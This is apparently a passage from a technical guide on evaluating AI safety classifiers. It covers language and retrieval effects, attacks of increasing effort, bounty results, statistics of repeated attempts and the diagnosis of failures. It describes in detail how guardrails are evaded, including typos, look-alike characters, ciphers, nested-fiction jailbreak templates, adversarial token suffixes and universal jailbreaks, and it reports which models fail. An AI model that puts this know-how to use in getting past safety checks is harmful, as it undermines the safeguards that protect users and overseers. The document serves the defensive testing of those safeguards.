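The results for gpt-oss-safeguard favour keeping the policy in English even when users write in another language. But DynaGuard did better with the translated policy, so an operator should test both versions. PolyGuard, trained for many languages, was the only one of these guardrails whose score didn't fall, but its score was low to begin with.

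Translation errors may account for part of the decline. Before filtering, the Igbo translations averaged a quality score of 92 out of 100 for conversations but only 43 for policies. The team discarded every pair in which either part scored below 70, a limit they had checked with native speakers of four of the languages.

Some models are more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied 61 model configurations in ten languages and found this pattern in 22 of them. It measured how often the main models complied with harmful requests and did not test separate classifiers.

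Developers can extend a classifier to more languages without collecting data in each one. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters and translated its training data into 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each cluster. The classifier then has to generalise to the other 87, so operators still need to test it in each language they serve. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports missed harm and false positives separately for each language, because a classifier may miss too much harmful content in one language and block too much safe content in another.

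### Retrieved documents

Many business chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before the main model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Even harmless documents can change a guardrail's verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts of five guardrails with and without them. Their measure needs no labels:

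flip rate = inputs whose verdict changes ÷ all inputs

As input filters, the guardrails changed their verdict on 10.9% of queries on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse. This implies its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. When the guardrails judged answers instead, they changed 8.4% of verdicts. In a sample of 150 of these changes checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

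One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, so length can't be the main reason. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts, though usually less often when the guardrails judged answers.

On 1,569 safe queries that sound harmful, the input filters changed about 14% of their verdicts, but two-thirds of those changes were corrections. This suggests that harmless reference text pushes guardrails towards "safe", which lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. Raising the threshold for flagging has the same effect, so setting it on traffic that includes retrieved documents might recover some of the lost recall, though She and colleagues didn't test this.

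The two remedies tested helped only a little. More reasoning lowered one guardrail's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents also reduced the number of flips in several cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by running the input filter on the user's question before the system adds any documents. The documents still need a separate check, because they may contain hidden instructions. If the classifier has to process the question and documents together, the operator can measure the flip rate on the service's own questions and documents. The operator can also check that the combined text fits within the classifier's input limit, since most queries with eight passages attached were too long for Llama Guard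 2 to process.

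## Testing against attackers of increasing effort

An attacker whose prompt gets blocked can change it and try again. A fixed test set can't reproduce this, however well it matches the operator's domain, so the operator also needs tests in which attackers put in progressively more effort. The tests that take the least effort should come first, because a classifier that fails on misspelled prompts isn't ready to be tested by a team of experts.

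| Test | What the attacker does | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alterations | Makes set changes, such as misspellings, to known prompts | The classifier copes with those changes | Every other change |
| Published attack collections | Reuses attacks that worked elsewhere | Copying one of those attacks is not enough | Whether the classifier only memorised them |
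| Automated search | Runs a program that changes the prompt according to the classifier's responses | That search failed within its budget | Better searches, larger budgets and human ideas |
| Expert red team | Studies the system for hours or weeks | Those specialists found nothing in that time | Other specialists, or more time |
| Public bounty | Competes with many others for a reward | Many different approaches failed at that price | Attackers who stay away or keep their methods secret |

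A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists.

### Fixed alterations of known prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 models in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. Thirteen were guardrails, and the other two were a general model, Mistral 7B, set up in two ways to act as a guardrail. The test used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones as controls.

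Bassani and Sanchez called a rise in the error rate negligible if it was at most 1 percentage point, moderate if it was more than 1 but less than 10 points, and severe if it was 10 points or more. With 100 prompts, two extra errors were enough for a "moderate" rating.

The simplest alteration put one typing error in each keyword. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 1% of the unsafe prompts when they were unaltered, and between 6% and 13% when they contained typos, depending on which of five kinds was used. It missed 20% when the attacker could pick the most effective kind for each prompt, which takes a little adaptation because the attacker has to see which typo works. The result matters in practice because this model accounted for 56% of guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025.

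The table gives results for four of the guardrails, as percentages. "Most effective" means the best choice for each prompt.

| | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Granite Guardian 3, 8B | MD-Judge | ShieldGemma, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe prompts missed** | | | | |
| Unaltered | 1 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Most effective typo | 20 | 2 | 47 | 48 |
| Most effective keyword disguise | 32 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| Indirect wording | 32 | 7 | 39 | 49 |
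| **Safe prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Unaltered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typos, worst of five kinds | 2 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Look-alike characters | 21 | 92 | 13 | 3 |

(For Llama Guard 3 and disguised keywords, the paper's text gives 30% but its results table gives 32%.)

A miss rate of 20% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Bassani and Sanchez warn against relying on the good results, because their unsafe prompts were blatant and a guardrail could do worse on subtler ones. They tested only English prompts and mostly models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and they left out commercial moderation services.

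### Why the test needs harmless prompts

Altered spelling barely reduced Granite Guardian's detection of unsafe prompts, partly because the models flagged altered text whether or not it was harmful. The smallest version 3 model flagged 3% of the safe control prompts in their original spelling, but 40–62% of them once they contained typos. All four Granite Guardian models flagged at least 92% of the safe prompts when these contained look-alike characters.

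Recall minus the false-positive rate roughly measures how well a guardrail still separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. When typos replaced a letter, Llama Guard 3 caught 87% of unsafe prompts and flagged 2% of safe ones, a difference of 85 points. The Granite Guardian models caught 99–100% of unsafe prompts but flagged more safe ones, so their differences ranged from 38 to 80 points. They could still separate the two, but less well than their recall suggests. This comparison uses default thresholds and counts both kinds of error equally. Comparing the models' recall at the same false-positive rate would be fairer.

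The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3 flagged 96% of unsafe prompts written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but also 95% of safe ones. In Morse code, it flagged no prompts of either kind. A test with only unsafe prompts would have made the model seem highly resistant to the substitution cipher and not at all resistant to Morse code, when it apparently couldn't read either.

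Few people disguise harmless requests on purpose, but many make typing errors. An operator whose users write quickly or in a second language should therefore also measure false positives on misspelled requests.

### Published attack collections

Bassani and Sanchez also put each of the 100 unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates that earlier researchers had collected, many of them from online forums. Llama Guard 3 missed only 10% of the resulting prompts on average, but it missed at least one version of every request, as did eight other models.

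MD-Judge missed nothing in this test, but it also flagged 89% of the safe requests in the same templates. Some of those flags may be defensible, because a template can tell the model to break its rules. Before counting errors, an operator has to decide whether the policy allows a harmless question inside such a template.

A classifier can also pass a test because it was trained on the attack. One published attack places a request inside nested fictional scenes, and the smallest Granite Guardian 3 model missed none of these prompts. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template while keeping its logic, and the model missed 98% when the attacker could choose the most effective scene. Llama Guard 3's miss rate rose from 15% to 68% in the same comparison. They conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on this attack or similar ones. Any operator can check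 for this with little effort by rewording a few published attacks and comparing the results.

An attacker needs almost no skill to break a system that fails at this level. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. The study concerns the model's built-in safeguards, but a separate classifier can have the same problem if nobody tests new versions against old attacks.

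Public rankings of AI models have begun to include such tests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a new one, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Like other tests of common techniques, it gives little evidence of how a model would withstand an attacker who invents a new technique.

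### Automated search

In an automated search, a program changes the prompt and uses the response to choose the next change. Bassani and Sanchez used an existing method that searches for a short string to add to the end of a prompt. A single added token got prompts past the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average, ranging from 8% for one Granite Guardian model to 97% for Llama Guard 2. The models missed about 7% of the same prompts without the token, so adding it raised the rate by roughly 37 percentage points. The published averages are 78% with two tokens and 96% with four.

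The same family of attack can look much weaker in a static test. Zizzo and colleagues included machine-found strings in their comparison, but these came from a search against a different model, Vicuna-13B. The 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0 caught 92% of all the malicious prompts in their main test set. When Bassani and Sanchez ran the search directly against this guardrail, it missed 77% of unsafe prompts with two added tokens and 97% with four, even though its developers had trained it on strings of this kind.

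Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that passed static tests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

How much an attacker can learn from each attempt depends on what they can see. The method that Bassani and Sanchez used needs the classifier's weights to calculate how each possible change to the input would move the score. Anyone can download the weights of an open guardrail, so an operator who uses one should assume that attackers can practise on a private copy. An attacker facing a hosted classifier may see only whether the system answered, so each attempt tells them less. Limits on the number of requests make the search harder still.

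A search can fail to find a successful attack because the search itself is poor. Before relying on a pass, the tester should run the same search program against a classifier with known weaknesses and confirm that the program finds them.

A successful attack has to get past the classifier and also get the main model to answer. Bassani and Sanchez tested the guardrails by themselves, so 44.5% isn't the share of prompts that would have produced harmful answers. They think one string could plausibly defeat both a guardrail and the model behind it, because four tokens were enough against guardrails and the method's inventors used 20 against main models.

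### Expert red teams

Skilled people can invent attacks that no current program would find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but needed more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak for the later one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

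These times apply only to the kind of harm tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A classifier trained on one category of harm protects mainly against that category. An operator who reads that a system "took seven hours to break" should check which requests the experts were trying to get answered.

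More capable main models aren't necessarily harder to attack. In a public competition on the security of AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute notes that greater capability can help the attacker when the main model can process a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't. The same classifier may therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next.

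Results from 2026 show the same spread. CNAS reported that the institute's testers broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. In July, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit, so breaking those two could cost slightly more or many times more.

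All these tests targeted complete systems, in which a classifier may be only one of several safeguards. They measure the overall effort an attacker needs, so they can't show how much of the protection comes from the classifier.

### Bounties and the Constitutional Classifiers tests

A bounty draws on more people and more varied ideas than a single expert team does. Anthropic has used bounties to test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on synthetic data based on a written policy. Participants received a list of dangerous questions and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them.

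| | Prototype, 2025 | Public demo, February 2025 | Production system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 | Not reported |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

#### The 2025 prototype

Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own accounts to estimate the hours spent on the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, although nine contained answers to more than six.

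The prototype that showed this resistance also refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. The much lower figures that people often quote are for a later version, which blocks content about chemical weapons. It raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and added 23.7% to computing costs. In the paper, that version was tested only with automated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the main model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

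#### The public demo

The public demo gives better evidence about human attackers facing a system that guards against chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic, the system withstood five days of attacks. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one with a clearly universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline. A test that ended on the fifth day would have reported no successes.

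Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 doesn't show that the prototype was stronger. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at random, averaging one every 3,700 hours, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

#### The 2026 systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

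| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme | Refusals of production traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system (probe and classifier) | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

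The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. The production system sends only about 5.5% of traffic to its more compute-intensive classifier. The 3.5% figure is relative to the older classifiers, whereas the 23.7% reported in 2025 was relative to the main model.

The paper also compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But its own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop didn't come from the new design.

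The production system appears harder to break, but the evidence for this is weaker because it depends on a single vulnerability. If the system had been exactly as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, that chance would have been about 48%. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, questions and the main models the classifiers protected.

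An unclaimed prize doesn't prove that a classifier is secure. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Measuring weakness and collecting training data

Red-teaming measures how weak a classifier is and produces examples that developers can use for retraining. Developers can't use the same attack for both purposes at once. After they train a classifier on an attack, blocking that attack shows that the repair worked but is little evidence of how well the classifier would withstand new attacks.

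For one set of automated tests, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been included in the training data.

Even attacks that the developer has held back can make a new version look too strong, because attackers wrote them to beat an older one. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming against several systems. About 14% succeeded against the main model alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Their improved classifiers did even better. However, Sharma and colleagues caution that the red-teamers had never targeted the improved version, so those results may not be representative.

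The 0.5% from the replay needs a baseline because most of the prompts were ineffective even without the classifiers. Only about 16% worked on a model with no safety training, probably because many red-teamers had changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. About 14% worked on the main model, and the classifiers let through about one in 28 of those, compared with one in 200 of all the prompts.

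A practical order is to freeze the classifier, run the full test and record the result before retraining. Anthropic took the first step in its public demo, leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. Showing that a retrained version is harder to break requires new attempts to break it.

### What repeated attempts do to a small miss rate

If a classifier blocks every attack in a test, its miss rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For *n* independent trials, that rate *p* satisfies:

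(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 trials, *p* is 0.99%, so the miss rate could still be near 1% even if none of them succeeds. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same value.

A miss rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 1% miss rate and 100 tries, this comes to 63%.

| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
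|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 independent tries, the classifier's miss rate would have to be about 0.005% or lower. Demonstrating this would take roughly 58,000 trials without a miss.

Published single-attempt figures also need to be converted to chances over many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon.

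#### Why real attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Even fixed alterations break this assumption. Llama Guard 3's miss rates for the five kinds of typo were 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8%. If the misses had been independent, at least one typo would have worked on about 39% of the prompts, but at least one worked on only 20%. The same prompts tended to get through each time, so trying another typo helped less than the formula predicts.

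Adaptive attackers usually break the assumption in the opposite direction, because they learn from each refusal. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure makes the next attempt 1.05 times as likely to succeed. By the hundredth attempt, the chance is 12.5%. This attacker has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing.

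A successful attack also affects later attempts, because attackers can reuse it and share it with others. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of test prompts, and all the misses use one disguise that always works. The 1% average doesn't describe any individual attacker's success rate, which is 100% after learning the disguise and zero before.

A test in which no attack succeeds is also weaker evidence when its prompts are related. If a test contains 30 prompts from each of ten attack families, and the classifier treats prompts from the same family alike, the test is closer to 10 independent trials than to 300. With no successful attacks in 10 independent trials, the failure rate across attack families could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

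#### Reporting success against effort

A single success rate doesn't show how fast an attacker improves, so a test report should plot the share of attackers who have succeeded against the number of attempts or hours. A curve that is still rising at the end suggests that more attackers would have succeeded in a longer test. In the public demo, all four people who answered every question did so on the last two of seven days.

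Estimates of the effort needed to break a classifier should include the time spent by attackers who gave up. Cunningham and colleagues report that one person found the production system's only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An operator who expects a single determined expert would pay more attention to the 30 hours, while one who expects many casual attackers would also want to know the total.

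Attacker effort can be measured in attempts for automated attacks and in hours for human red-teamers, but it is better to report both. Red-teamers of the production system made about 114 attempts per hour, compared with 81 in the public demo, so the same number of attempts can represent different amounts of work. A dollar cost, as used in FAR.AI's leaderboard, can combine labour and computing, provided the report states the price of each.

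### A reporting checklist

A claim that a classifier withstood an attack is hard to use without five pieces of information.

1. **Attacker knowledge.** The report should say whether attackers had the classifier's weights, saw its scores or saw only which requests the system refused. It should also describe any help they received. Sharma and colleagues explained the prototype's design to participants and told them which of their answers had passed the 50% mark. The public demo went further, with an automatic grader that gave quick feedback. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

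2. **Budget.** This covers the number of active attackers, their experience, their tools, and the hours, attempts and money they spent. For a bounty, it includes the reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could collect payment at half the detail of an unguarded answer, so they had less reason to look for stronger attacks.

3. **Success criterion.** Getting past the classifier, getting an answer and getting a useful answer are different results. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with two attacks that split up and disguise text. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other, so an attacker can pay for a bypass with worse answers. Automatic graders bring errors of their own, and many of the prototype's best-scoring reports succeeded through sheer length or by asking a more innocent question. Ferreira (2026),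 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and their ease of use. Reporting these separately would be more informative than a count of successes.

4. **False-positive rate.** The figure must come from the same version and threshold that the attackers faced. It should cover ordinary traffic and also harmless prompts with the same disguises as the attacks. Without these figures, a reader can't distinguish a robust classifier from one that blocks nearly half of all traffic.

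5. **Safeguards active.** The report should list every layer in place, including the main model's own refusals, and say whether the operator banned accounts or repaired weaknesses during the test. It should also confirm that the test used the complete deployed system. One report on the prototype at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

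## Finding which factor caused a failure

A failed test reveals a weakness in a classifier, but fixing it requires knowing the cause. The cause is hard to find because the four factors tend to change together. A newer classifier usually has more training data, a different base model and more adversarial testing than the one it replaces. Meta, for example, built the first Llama Guard on Llama 2, the second on Llama 3 and the 8-billion-parameter version of the third on Llama 3.1. If a later version withstands an attack that defeated an earlier one, any of these changes could be responsible.

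### Changing one factor at a time

In a controlled comparison, the tester compares two versions of a classifier that differ in only one factor. The base model, training procedure, prompt template and test prompts otherwise stay the same. The tester also sets the thresholds so that both versions have the same false-positive rate. Training each version several times with different random seeds shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

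In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a small guardrail trained with and without certain types of data. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and records of AI agents at work, and trained the guardrail on these along with the original prompts and answers. Leaving out the records of single agents lowered F1 by about 4 points on two benchmarks of agent behaviour, while leaving out the user prompts lowered it by less than 0.3 points. However, the agent records were also the largest part of the data, with 3,992 examples, so some of the drop may come from training on fewer examples.

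Small test sets can undermine a comparison too. *GuardNet* kept the training data the same and strengthened regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising that data. F1 rose by only 0.048, and the paper concludes that varied data matters more. But it also reports that its test sets, of 50 and 200 prompts, are too small to establish statistical significance.

A two-by-two design can show whether one factor's effect depends on another, which changing one factor at a time can't. It needs four versions: the original, one with only factor A changed, one with only factor B changed, and one with both changed.

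interaction = (score with both − score with B only) − (score with A only − original score)

If the result is zero, changing A has the same effect whether or not B changes.

Ming and colleagues ran all six rounds of updates to Sangfor's guardrail on models of several sizes, so their results allow such a comparison. In the table, factor A is the new training data and factor B is model size. Recall on the published attack is calculated from F1.

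| Test | Model size | Before updates | After updates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims (F1) | 1.7B | 21.6 | 99.1 | 77.6 |
| | 8B | 20.3 | 99.5 | 79.1 |
| Classical Chinese rewriting, Sangfor's test set (F1) | 1.7B | 72.7 | 96.2 | 23.6 |
| | 8B | 88.5 | 97.2 | 8.7 |
| Classical Chinese rewriting, published attack (recall) | 1.7B | 60% | 89% | 29 |
| | 8B | 65% | 95% | 30 |

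Nearly all of the difference on false territorial claims came from the new data, and almost none from model size. On Sangfor's own set of classical Chinese prompts, the two factors seem to interact (−14.9 points), because the updates helped the smaller model much more than the larger one.

That interaction is doubtful because the larger model started at 88.5 and so could gain at most 11.5 points. The updates removed 75% of its shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 86% for the smaller model, which is a much smaller difference than in raw points. Size also can't explain the smaller model's low starting score, since a 2-billion-parameter model with the same initial training data scored 89.1. On the published attack, the interaction is only about one point.

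The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. Sangfor's system selects training examples based on the current model's errors, so the two model sizes may have trained on somewhat different data.

### What successive releases can show about age

Developers rarely publish controlled comparisons, so operators often compare successive releases. In Young's tests, Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion parameters) correctly classified 84.8% of the public prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) correctly classified 56.2%. On the new prompts, version 3.3 scored 46.9% and version 3.2 scored 49.7%, a difference of four prompts out of 145, which is well within the margin of error.

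The newer release did better on public prompts but not detectably better on new ones. These results don't establish that its being newer caused the improvement, because the two models also differ in size, and 500 of the 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, older than both releases. Testing the effect of age requires attacks that appeared after the older model's training data was collected but before the newer model's was.

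Much of the gap may exist because the older model often gave no usable verdict on harmful prompts, not because it was worse at recognising harm. When it did give a verdict on these prompts, it was right about 80% of the time, close to the newer model's overall recall of 77.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts that got verdicts may have been easier. The newer model seems better at allowing harmless prompts, since it handled 88.0% of them correctly, while the older model blocked 25.7%.

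The Llama Guard series gives a different pattern. Bassani and Sanchez measured these miss rates on 100 unsafe prompts:

| Classifier | Base model | Unaltered prompts | Most effective typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2, 7B | 14% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, 8B | 8% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 1% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Llama 3.2, 1B | 3% | 44% |
| Aegis Defensive | Llama 2, 7B | 0% | 24% |

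Llama Guard 2 withstood typos no better than the first version, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 did much better. The improvement probably didn't come from flagging more prompts overall, because none of these classifiers flagged more than 3% of safe prompts with typos. Keeping up with new attacks can't explain it either, because typos aren't new.

The other two rows help narrow down the cause. The smaller Llama Guard 3 belongs to the same generation but missed 44%, so a newer generation isn't enough by itself. Nvidia's Aegis Defensive has the same base model as the first Llama Guard but missed half as many prompts, so a large improvement didn't require a newer base model. The difference in safety training is a more plausible explanation.

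A newer release can also do worse than the one before it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on English and Chinese prompts, including many disguised requests. F1 rose from 39.9 for the first Llama Guard to 70.5 for Llama Guard 2 and 73.1 for the larger Llama Guard 3, then fell to 66.5 for Llama Guard 4. Most of that decline came from Chinese, where F1 fell from 73.3 to 57.4, while in English it fell from 73.1 to 69.1. The decline looks more like a problem with Chinese than a general loss of ability.

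The 30-point rise in F1 from the first Llama Guard to Llama Guard 2 is hard to interpret because Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged many safe prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have an F1 of about 70 to 73, so some of the gain may come from flagging more prompts.

### Whether size is the cause

Young found that smaller guardrails outperformed larger versions in two model families, and suggests that larger models may memorise benchmark patterns. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was 59.9% accurate, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model misclassified 35.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the larger one. Subtracting these rates from each model's recall gives 22 percentage points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger, so they separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well.

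The smaller ShieldGemma's advantage is harder to dismiss, because the two versions wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless prompts. The 2-billion-parameter version caught 44.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, compared with 32.2% and 4.1% for the 9-billion-parameter version. But Wu and colleagues found that the larger version did better in both families, by 25 F1 points for Llama Guard 3 and 11 for ShieldGemma. Neither study held the false-positive rate constant, so we can't tell from them whether size helps.

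A classifier's size matters little if its training data doesn't cover the harm. On Sangfor's test of false territorial claims, Qwen3Guard's F1 score was 27 with 0.6 billion parameters, 14 with 4 billion and 21 with 8 billion, while Sangfor's updated 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 99. Qwen3Guard's scores may partly reflect a policy that doesn't treat these claims as harmful, and a larger model wouldn't fix that either.

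Pham and colleagues found a similar result with unfamiliar input formats. Their training raised the smallest model's F1 by 45 points on average across three benchmarks. The same training changed the scores of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by at most about one point. These benchmarks measure how well a classifier handles agent records and custom policies, not how well it resists an attacker.

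Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled study of resistance to attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used a family of models pretrained on the same data, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as detecting spam, then searched for a short string that would change its classification. They counted only inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it already made wouldn't be counted as successful attacks.

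Among models not trained on attacks, larger ones were often harder to fool. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models on successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. Any initial lead they had stayed about the same, so there was little sign that model size and training interacted on the original attack.

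Model size and training on attacks did interact when the attack changed. After training on attacks that placed a string at the end of an email, larger models also resisted most attacks that inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size remained vulnerable to strings at the beginning. The tests mostly used simple classification tasks rather than full guardrail policies, but the results suggest that a larger model helps most when the developer also trains it on attacks.

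### Prompt templates and classifiers that answer

A language-model guard receives each input inside a prompt template, the fixed instructions that tell it what to judge and how to reply. Changing the template can change the results even though the classifier's weights stay the same. Young tested five guardrails with seven templates:

| Guardrail | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
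|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma's accuracy varies across templates by more than the 7.7-point difference between its two sizes, so the choice of template could account for that difference. Its own template gave 63.2%, and the best score came from a template designed for another guardrail. That template isn't necessarily better, because blocking every prompt in this test would give 64.7% accuracy, and a template could raise the score just by making the classifier flag more prompts.

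*Safety-Flag* shows such a change in error rates for general models used as moderators. Its prompt asks the model to choose between two lettered answers, "flag" and "do not flag". On an ethics benchmark, Gemma-2-9B missed 6% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 26% of harmless ones. When the researchers swapped the two letters, the model missed 46% and wrongly flagged 4%.

The order of rules in a written policy can also affect accuracy. *LPG* reports that shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. In another test, the team deleted only the rule that a conversation had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for a general model half its size. An operator can use this test to check whether a classifier is applying the policy or relying on what it learned in training.

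Some classifiers fail by answering the request instead of labelling it. Young found long, conversational answers in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron Safety Guard and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. Young suggests that certain prompts bring back the behaviour of the general assistant the classifier is based on. Young identified these responses with an automated check and verified only a sample by hand.

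The consequences depend on how the surrounding system handles a missing label. A system that allows unlabeled inputs lets harmful ones through, while one that blocks them may refuse harmless requests. The classifier's answer can also be harmful if the system displays or stores it.

Reading the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels always gives a score, but that score means little when the classifier assigns both labels very low probabilities. Another option is a classification head, a small added layer that outputs only scores. *SingGuard-NSFA* tested this by adding heads to Llama Guard 3 without changing the original weights. It trained the heads on its own data, so any improvement over ordinary Llama Guard 3 could come from the new data, the new output method, or both.

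### An order for diagnosing a missed input

Before looking for a cause, the operator should rerun the missed input with the exact template and settings used in production. If the classifier gives no label, the operator should first fix how the system reads its output. Otherwise, the operator can narrow down the cause with six questions.

1. **Is the label agreed?** Two reviewers apply the written policy separately. If they disagree, the policy needs clarifying. If both judge the input harmless, the classifier was right.

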